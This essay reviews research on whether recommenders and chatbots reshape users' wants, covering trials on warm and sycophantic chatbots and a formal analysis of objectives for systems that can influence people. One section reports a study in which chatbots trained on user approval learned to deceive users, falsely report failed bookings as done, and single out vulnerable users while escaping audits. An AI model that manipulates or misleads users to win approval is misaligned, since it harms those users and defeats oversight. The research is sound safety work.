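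Researchers also disagree about whether recommenders narrow what people choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that some studies find filter bubbles that reduce the variety of what each person sees while others don't, and that the conflict may come partly from how they measure diversity. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* proposes adjusting the data for the system's own earlier predictions, so that the effects of its recommendations aren't treated as users' tastes. This improved recommendations in simulations. There is also some evidence from people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports the result in its title from experiments with hundreds of participants, in which the rankings changed as people responded.

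Feedback loops also make it hard to judge a recommender by its accuracy. Suppose a system predicts that someone will watch a cooking video and puts it at the top of the screen, and the person watches it because it is there. The prediction helped cause the outcome it predicted, and researchers call such predictions performative. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a system gets better at predicting people as they are, from steering, in which it moves them towards its predictions. Both reduce errors, so improving accuracy doesn't show which one a platform is doing.

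In *Like It or Not* (2026), the philosophers Donal Khosrowi and Lukas Beck argue more broadly that researchers justify recommenders by claiming that the systems estimate what users prefer and then supply it, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If a recommendation helps to cause a choice, the choice is poor evidence that the user already had that preference. Badly served users can leave, which is some check on a platform, but a weak one if the alternatives work the same way, and no check if the people who stay have come to like what they get.

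### Wants that viewing records miss

Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2025) asks how feeds affect people's ability to be authentic, which he thinks partly means acting on desires they endorse on reflection. A person who stops for twelve seconds at an eye-catching video may like such videos, think them a waste of time, hate this particular one, or have turned away to talk to their spouse. A feed that relies on viewing time treats each of these as a reason to show more such videos. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that counts a predicted share ten times as much as a predicted like and subtracts points for likely clickbait, but has no term for whether the viewer would rather be watching something else.

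Brown also cites the most direct evidence that people's wants and their behaviour differ. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. The experiment covered phone use in general, so it can't isolate the effect of recommenders. But it counts somewhat against the idea that apps have taught people to want what they supply, because people who had fully come to want it wouldn't ask for less.

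Feeds may also help people find out what they want, which is the other part of authenticity in Brown's account. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after streaming services kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian themes. Brown thinks recommendations can improve self-knowledge if people reflect on them instead of simply accepting them. He also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown posts for conservative women because of where she lives. Unaware of this, she concludes that she must behave like one and cuts back contact with her family. Someone in her position could change her life to fit a false belief about herself, so Brown wants recommenders to explain their suggestions.

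One of these cases is an anecdote and the other is invented, so they can't show how often feeds reveal wants or create them. The experiments can't either, because researchers have hardly measured wants. In theory, some feeds would gain by changing what their users want, but researchers have mostly found small shifts in opinion, and often none they could detect. A platform could measure wants by keeping a random one percent of new users on a date-ordered feed for a year, then offering everyone the same menu of videos. It would then give everyone the date-ordered feed for a month and offer the menu again.

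## Do chatbots change what people want?

A video feed can only choose among existing videos, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so training can fit what it says to whatever earns approval. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train these models further on people's ratings of their replies, which makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. Most raters have been paid workers, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of ordinary users instead, because that feedback is free and shows whether customers are pleased.

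A thumbs-up, like the nightly ratings in the invented feed, doesn't show whether a reply gave users what they asked for, misled them, or persuaded them to want something easier to supply. Training on thumbs-ups can therefore reward any of the three. A few messages can also be enough to change what someone asks for.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues began with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on the ones that users had rated especially well or badly.

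The experiments used four settings. In one, users wanted approval for something that would harm them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, users asked political questions, and it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to believe. In the third, users hadn't decided whether to do something risky. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the last, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had mostly behaved well.

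Only part of this is a change in wants. The first two chatbots indulged what users already wanted or believed, and the false booking gave users a false belief. Questioning the trip comes closest, because the chatbot can't supply the ticket and so earns approval by making the traveller want it less, as the fox did to himself. The third setting also makes undecided people willing, but the researchers call it unrealistic because it assumes that the risky choice turns out pleasantly.

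Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic by assuming that most users would rate sensible advice highly and only a few would reward harmful encouragement. The background notes on those few included hints that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced. Even when such users made up only 2 percent, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the hints and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

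Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that sensible advice pleases 90 percent of ordinary users and 30 percent of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible ones. A chatbot would then please the most users by giving sensible advice to the ordinary users and encouragement to the susceptible ones.

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 98 ordinary users | Approvals from 2 susceptible users | Total |
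|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone sensibly | 88.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 |
| Encourages everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 88.2 | 1.8 | 90.0 |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the score, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would give sensible advice. One that can tell them apart gains 1.2 approvals per 100 users by treating them differently. The behaviour is also hard to detect. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of seeing no susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated their manipulative models no worse than the original.

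The users in these experiments were programs, the researchers had planted the hints, and the 2 percent result comes from one of four settings. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the training could reward only changes that brought approval immediately. The experiments show that training on user approval can lead a model to pick out vulnerable users, but they don't show whether companies have trained such models or how many real users would reward them.

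### Liking and wanting

Trials with people have the opposite limitation. The users are real, but the researchers fix the chatbot's behaviour in advance and don't train it on the participants' reactions.

The most detailed of these trials relies on a distinction between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. They usually go together, but a smoker may barely enjoy cigarettes and still crave them. Of the two, wanting is closer to a preference, since liking is a feeling. But people can crave things they would rank low if they thought about it.

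Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether warm, friendly chatbots separate the two. They made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that expressed emotion, told people about itself and showed a personal interest in them. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and took a survey a month later. The researchers didn't randomly divide people between the two studies, so comparisons across them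 are weaker.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time, and the rest from people finding the warm ones less engaging.

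Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with warm versions scored about 6 points higher on average, and sadness increased over the month for everyone, faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be an ordinary reaction to that loss. A better measure of preference is whether people intended to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, these intentions were 5.8 points higher in people who had used warm versions than in those who had used cold ones, adjusting for their initial intentions. In the single-conversation study, warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

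Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23.0 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. About a quarter of people would land in that group by chance if both trends were pure noise, so the comparison between versions is more informative. Warm versions produced one additional such person for every 23 users, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

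The month of warm conversation had no discernible effect on psychosocial health, which covers depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. The warm versions left people wanting more AI company, even though people didn't find them more helpful than the cold ones.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the same moderate level of warmth. A developer who tried these five versions and kept the most engaging one would therefore have chosen the one that left people most attached, without measuring attachment. The invented team kept the filler feed in the same way. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than that peak.

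### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whom they would rather confide in. Their three experiments had 1,951 participants in total, and one was only a survey of 250 people. In the other two, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their preference, and the two exchanged messages for five minutes.

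In Shi and colleagues' study, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to a chatbot said afterwards that they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The reported group sizes imply that about 68 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second had picked the chatbot beforehand. Talking to a chatbot therefore raised the share choosing AI by about 2 points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. The comparison is rough because the wording of the choice changed slightly. Most of the gap comes from people who wanted a human listener after trying one. Those people had also found their partner much less judgmental than they expected.

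Participants rated the chatbot above the human listener only if they had asked for a chatbot. But when Shi and colleagues had another language model score the chatbot's replies for empathy, replies to people who had wanted a chatbot scored no differently from replies to people who hadn't.

A fourth study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lasted 28 days. The 981 people in the analysis talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

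| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics used the same chatbot for as long, so they make a good comparison group. Personal conversations moved 12.8 percentage points more people towards AI than non-personal ones did, and 8.8 points more away from humans. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people say they want. The human option also wasn't limited to strangers, as it had been in the experiments.

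The study has weaknesses. The analysis included fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The groups differed on the first day despite random assignment, although the analysis adjusts for this. The researchers asked participants whom they would choose but didn't observe whom they turned to. After a month of personal conversations, 72 percent said they would still choose a human.

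Four of the same researchers discuss this study again in a policy paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. These are the changes in the first row of the table, from the same 981 people, so they aren't a second finding. Both figures are percentage points; in relative terms, the share choosing AI rose by more than a third.

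The policy paper adds an argument about how such shifts build up. Many people start confiding in a chatbot without planning to. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, mention a quarrel with a colleague and get a kind reply. A good experience makes another such conversation more likely, and the researchers think this effect is stronger with a chatbot than with a friend, because a chatbot is always available and never tired. Availability also matters to whoever pays for the support. A clinic with a long waiting list for counsellors could raise its satisfaction score if patients came to prefer a chatbot, which would cost far less than hiring more counsellors.

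### Flattery and other people

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants in total, of one form of sycophancy, in which the chatbot actively affirms a user's views and reasoning. In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was affirming, neutral or challenging.

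People who used the affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot, but they didn't spend less time with others.

Satisfaction with other people fell even though the amount of contact hadn't. Ibrahim and colleagues think the affirming chatbot raised the standard by which its users judged human company. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. A raised standard would resemble Elster's account of industrialization, in which wants rose and contentment fell. The drop could also be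 rescaling, with people only grading their friends more strictly. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the effect is small.

Another explanation is that people who complained about a friend to a flattering chatbot came away thinking worse of them. The researchers tested this with 1,099 other participants and found no such effect after one conversation.

In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice. A company that let its users choose would therefore often give them the version that made their friends seem less satisfying.

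### What happens after the trial

The findings so far don't show how long a shift lasts. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a 2024 experiment in which one group used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day for five weeks and another carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey. The two groups no longer differed detectably in dependence on AI, motives for using it or attitudes towards it. The groups were small, so the survey could have missed a modest lasting effect.

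Across both groups, the average dependence score rose from 6.01 before the experiment to 6.87 at the follow-up, on a scale from 5 to 20, while positive attitudes towards AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 out of 5. These changes only loosely resemble wanting chatbots more while liking them less. An attitude towards AI isn't the pleasure of using a chatbot, and negative attitudes also fell, from 3.45 to 3.17, so people's feelings about AI had weakened in general. Suh and colleagues included a scale for liking but didn't analyse it. Nobody in the study went without AI for the year, and the chatbots themselves changed, so the rise in dependence can't be attributed to any particular cause.

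The dependence score may also not measure what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a paper on young adults, finds that current scales for AI dependence don't match people's own views of whether they are dependent.

Another way to find out how a chatbot has changed people is to have them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), and met others in person more often. Two weeks after the trial ended, those who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely than the one-day group. They also said they were using AI less, although the usage records that some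 of them shared showed no clear difference.

More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the study concerns people who had turned to a chatbot instead of colleagues and friends more for help than to confide. Some said that during the break they asked other people the questions they would have asked a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask whether the two-week break had changed whom participants preferred to ask. But the result does suggest that people can use a chatbot every day without noticing what they lose by doing so.

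### Learning or reshaping?

Suppose a man wants to talk to someone who listens and won't judge him, and assumes a chatbot would be useless for this. He tries one and finds that it does both. He now prefers the chatbot, but he wants the same things from a confidant as before and has only learned that a chatbot can provide them. Suppose instead that he used to value a confidant who knew his family and would tell him when he was wrong, and that after months of agreeable conversation with the chatbot he no longer cares about either. Then his wants have changed towards what the chatbot easily provides.

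Much of the evidence fits the first story. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with a chatbot greatly raised people's opinion of its emotional support. Participants who had first asked for a human then rated that support as highly as those who had asked for a chatbot had expected to rate it. The 28-day study also fits, because the people whose preferences didn't change were those whose conversations taught them nothing about how a chatbot handles personal matters. If this is all that happened, the change is no more objectionable than learning that a new colleague is a good listener.

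The trial by Kirk and colleagues is harder to explain as learning. If one pleasant conversation taught people that warm chatbots were good company, the lesson should have lasted a month, and it apparently didn't. After four weeks, people wanted more AI companionship from the warm versions even though they felt less and less understood by them. People who are learning how good something is should want it less as they rate it lower. But for 45.2 percent of participants, liking and wanting rose together, as learning would predict. Some people may also have learned that they enjoy this kind of company even when it doesn't understand them very well.

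Learning from experience can also mislead people. After a few good conversations with a chatbot, someone has learned what it is like now, but not how confiding in it for a year would affect their friendships.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a longer trial. One group would talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day. Another would have a single conversation and then read an honest account of what the daily users experienced. Each week, the researchers would ask everyone how good they thought chatbots and friends were at listening and, separately, what they wanted from a confidant. At the end, everyone would go a month without chatbots and then choose again.

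| What the researchers would compare | If people mainly learned | If their wants mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users and those with one conversation and an honest account | Both shift by about the same amount | Daily users shift much more |
| When the shift happens | Early, then it levels off | It goes on after people's expectations have become accurate |
| What people want from a confidant | Stays the same | Moves towards what chatbots supply |
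| The choice after a month without chatbots | The preference remains | The preference may fade |

In the last comparison, Elster's test of returning people to their old situation, a preference that fades probably did not come from learning, but one that remains could come from either learning or attachment. The third comparison is the most direct, but none of these trials included it. They measured how understood people felt or whom they would choose, but not whether being understood mattered as much to them as it had at the start.

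Such a trial would have to be large, because people drop out. If it lost participants at the same rate as the 28-day study, researchers would need to enrol about 5,200 people to finish with 1,000 in each group. They should also survey the people who drop out, since those who disliked the chatbot's effect on them are probably among the first to leave.

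## Can a system be aligned with preferences it can change?

Developers could run a trial that measured exactly how a chatbot changes people's wants and still not know which wants to aim for. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. A month later she asks it for fast food. Refusing would follow her original wishes, and ordering the food would follow her current ones. The choice is harder if the assistant has been soothing her worries about her diet, like the one described at the start, because then it helped to bring about the second request.

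Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing reward functions with a case like this. They build a mathematical model in which a system can change the person it serves, use it to compare eight objectives a designer might choose, and find a serious fault in each.

### A model of someone who changes

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the states that the person can be in and gives each of them its own reward function. It is written as

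⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states the person can be in, and θ is any one of them. T gives the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes a particular action. R_θ is the rule a person in state θ uses to score a step.

A person in state θ can score any step, including one that happens while they are in another state. For example, a man may judge his drunken phone calls differently when he is sober than when he is drunk. θ covers moods and beliefs as well as wants, because the methods that estimate people's reward functions can't reliably tell these apart.

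The invented video feed fits this model if its user has two states, an original one in which they score a documentary at 10 and filler at 4, and a later one in which they score the documentary at 3 and filler at 9.

To say whether a system influences someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if

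P(θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … under the policy) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … under inaction),

that is, if it alters how the person's states are likely to develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that does best by that objective influences the person.

This differs from the control incentive in the causal diagrams. Over 30 days the video feed has a control incentive on the user's tastes, but the better of the two feeds does not change those tastes. If the tastes would also have stayed the same without any feed, there is no incentive for influence in the new sense until the horizon reaches 32 days. The new definition is broader in one respect, because it counts side effects. If the best policies happen to change people, there is an incentive for influence even when the system gains nothing from the change itself.

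A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest total when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The feed is normatively ambiguous because the mixed feed is better by the original tastes and the filler feed is better by the later ones.

### Bob and Diana

A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but he recovers as soon as it stops influencing him. The scores below come from another example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to this one.

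| Who scores the step | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would never want to see the theories, even if he came to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist would always want to see them. The example therefore leaves it unclear whose preferences should count.

If each step gets the score that Bob gives it at the time, showing him theories for H steps earns 100H − 200 and leaving him alone earns 10H. Influence therefore still pays from the third step, by 100 to 30, even though leaving him alone earns something. (A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon. That is true if the Bob who exists at the end scores everything, but not if he scores each step as it happens.)

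In the matching example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100, but once energized she rates further nudges 100 and being left alone −100. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would think the trainer is doing Diana a favour.

A formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities can't rate the trainer as acceptable and the conspiracy feed as unacceptable, because the numbers are the same in both cases. An objector could answer that the model should have included whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on leaving something out, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from people. The objector is right in principle, because how we judge influence depends partly on facts that a table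 of scores leaves out, including whether the influence is open, whether it works through reasons and whether the influencer profits from it.

### Eight objectives

Objectives can be compared using R(θ, t), the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person is in state θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. θ′_t is the state they would have been in at step t if the system had taken no action. Σ adds up the scores over the steps, and when outcomes depend on chance, the system maximizes the average total.

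| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Each moment belongs to the person living through it | The system gains by moving people into states with higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People often judge best in hindsight | Objections from before the change count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | New wants can't raise the score, since only the first ones count | It holds people to their first wants, and can still change them |
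| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(θ′_t, t) | People may change as they would have done anyway | It can't help people do better than that, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies that don't influence the person | Without influence, real-time scores look trustworthy | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t) for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Some influence pays at once, and the system can do less |
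| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ_p, t) for one chosen state θ_p | Some states are wiser than others | Someone has to choose the state, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | No total: a policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction | Nobody the person might become loses by it | Often only inaction is left |

Several of these resemble what developers already do. A recommender that learns from clicks over many steps resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them, and a reply with flattery or hidden faults can score well. The matches are loose, because ordinary training methods have no explicit rule for how to treat a person who changes.

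Applied to the feed, the first three objectives give these totals for 100 days.

| Objective | Mixed feed | Filler feed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 580 | 800 |
| Final reward | 580 | 900 |
| Initial reward | 580 | 400 |

Final reward adds 100 points to the filler feed's total because the changed user rescores the first 20 days at 9 instead of 4. It also favours filler as soon as the user's tastes have changed, rather than only from day 32.

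Real-time reward can also favor a change just because it makes people give higher scores. In one of the paper's examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, even though they would rather be left alone in both states.

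A defender of real-time reward could say that natural Bob's −100 is too small. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score that step at −10,000, and the system would leave him alone for a long time. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to offset the penalty, and that neither Bob would have a reason to stop raising them.

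### Why the first wants aren't safe either

Only initial reward rules out the filler feed, and it works there because the user's first tastes were worth keeping. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the best policy under initial reward is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again. This is lock-in, in which a system holds people to the preferences they had when it learned them.

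A therapy chatbot could likewise encourage a patient's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the start, even if he was about to start questioning them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, in which a human player and a robot carry onions to the pots and take plates of soup to the counter. The player comes to enjoy whichever job he does more. Suppose he starts out liking only plates. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until he gives up and carries onions. Under initial reward, it has a reason to block the onions, in case he comes to enjoy carrying them. The researchers reasoned through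 these cases without training a robot, but the cases show that protecting someone's original preferences can take as much interference as changing them.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also change a person's wants. The paper adapts a case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never starts. An assistant that follows his initial wants will push him into it, and he then hates the life and scores each step of it at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his initial wants.

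The paper calls this outcome undesirable but acknowledges that readers may disagree with such judgments. Anyone who agrees with Mill that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied might want Derek to write his poems.

Natural shifts reward was meant to reduce lock-in by using the wants a person would have had without the system. It doesn't help Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the system, so the assistant still pushes him. It is also useless to people whose wants would have got worse on their own.

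Privileged reward could use the wants of an idealized Derek instead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues see no practical way to find out what an idealized Derek would want. Nobody can put Derek into that state and ask him, and no known method can infer his idealized answers from his actual, biased ones.

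### What the horizon changes

A designer who can't find the right objective might hope to prevent influence by choosing the right horizon. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the horizon should be short or long. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's tastes takes 20 days, a system that trains on ten-day stretches can't finish doing it within one stretch.

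Second, a longer horizon can make influence worthwhile, as it does for Bob from the third step. The paper's Theorem 1 covers a class of cases in which this must happen. The person has just two states, θ_u (uninfluenced) and θ_i (influenced), and nothing happens by chance. The person enters θ_i only if the system takes a certain action in a world state that it can reach, and never goes back. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the very long run, starting from world state s and personal state θ. Let s_0 be the world state at the start and s_i the one that follows the influencing action. If some policy π satisfies

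r̄(π, s_i, θ_i) − max r̄(π_u, s_0, θ_u) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is taken over all policies π_u that never influence the person, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if an influenced person yields a higher long-run average than an uninfluenced one, the best policies will eventually include the influence. The proof rests on the fact that getting the person into θ_i takes a fixed number of steps and so has a limited cost, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing.

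The feed meets the theorem's conditions if the world state records how many days of filler the user has just seen. The long-run average is 9 points a day after the change and 5.8 without it, so filler must eventually score higher in total. The theorem doesn't determine when, but the earlier calculation gave day 32. Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers, although influencing him still increases reward. The theorem doesn't show that the influence is bad, since it would also apply to Diana's trainer if she kept her taste for exercise permanently.

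Third, a longer horizon can reveal harmful effects of influence that a shorter one hides. Suppose a reader scores an honest headline at 5 and clickbait at 8, but after being misled by clickbait trusts nothing and scores everything at 3. A system with a one-day horizon chooses clickbait. Over two days, clickbait first gives a total of 8 + 3 = 11, while an honest headline followed by clickbait gives 5 + 8 = 13, so a system with a two-day horizon starts with the honest headline. If the second day is the last, it shows clickbait then. If it plans again every morning, always looking two days ahead, it keeps putting clickbait off.

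Initial reward does worse than both, because the trusting reader of the first day would score clickbait at 8 every time.

As the horizon grows, influence can also become optimal and then stop being optimal. In another of the paper's examples, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

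A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, which looks myopic, but picks the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. YouTube was doing this in 2016, according to Carroll and colleagues. Each time the platform retrains the system, the new predictions reflect how long people watched under the previous policy, and the system switches to the choices that led to the longest sessions. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. The argument simplifies how platforms work, since they also filter and reorder what a system selects. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a system is myopic just because it chooses one item at a time. Another reason is the copying of successful programs, which Krueger and colleagues tried to counter with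 context swapping.

### Letting every self veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, doesn't try to avoid influence altogether. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when R_θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. ParetoUD never adds up scores from different states of a person, so a state in which the person gives high scores can't outweigh the others.

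The rule allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can talk Taylor into either. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career the system promoted, but the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor either way.

But an action is ruled out if the person would reject it in any state they could reach, including states the system never brings about. A system that could turn someone into a compulsive gambler may do only what the gambler would also accept, even if it never changes the person's habits. The more ways a system can change people, the more sets of preferences its other actions must satisfy.

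The result also depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a feed because it has to show something. The table gives ParetoUD's results for the two feeds under three definitions of inaction. The first case assumes that an evening without the feed is worth 0 by either set of tastes.

| What counts as inaction | Its total by the original tastes | Its total by the later tastes | Which feeds pass |
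|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 0 | 0 | Both |
| The mixed feed | 580 | 720 | Only the mixed feed |
| The filler feed | 400 | 900 | Only the filler feed |

If the comparison is having no feed at all, ParetoUD doesn't favor either documentaries or filler, because replacing a documentary with filler loses 6 points by one set of tastes and gains 6 by the other. If the comparison is the filler feed, ParetoUD favors keeping the filler. A platform that had already dropped its documentaries could then cite the rule as a reason not to bring them back. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example, they treat honest news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

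### Is every objective too permissive or too cautious?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical. In the examples of Bob, Derek, clickbait and Diana, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every outcome the researchers judge undesirable, and both do so by choosing inaction each time. A rule that always chose inaction would also rule out teaching and therapy, which are meant to change people.

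The examples prove that each of the eight objectives fails in some cases. They don't rule out other objectives, such as Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves. The comparison of Bob and Diana applies more broadly, because any formula that uses only the scores and probabilities must treat the two alike. A weighted average would also treat them alike, unless Bob and Diana supplied different weights. So the problem may have a solution, but it will need information that the scores don't contain.

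The faults also matter less for a system with a narrow job. According to the paper, real-time reward over a long enough horizon serves Derek well and mostly avoids clickbait, so a designer who knew which kind of influence to guard against could choose an objective to suit. The designer of a general assistant would have to guard against several kinds at once, because its users would include people like Bob, Derek and Diana.

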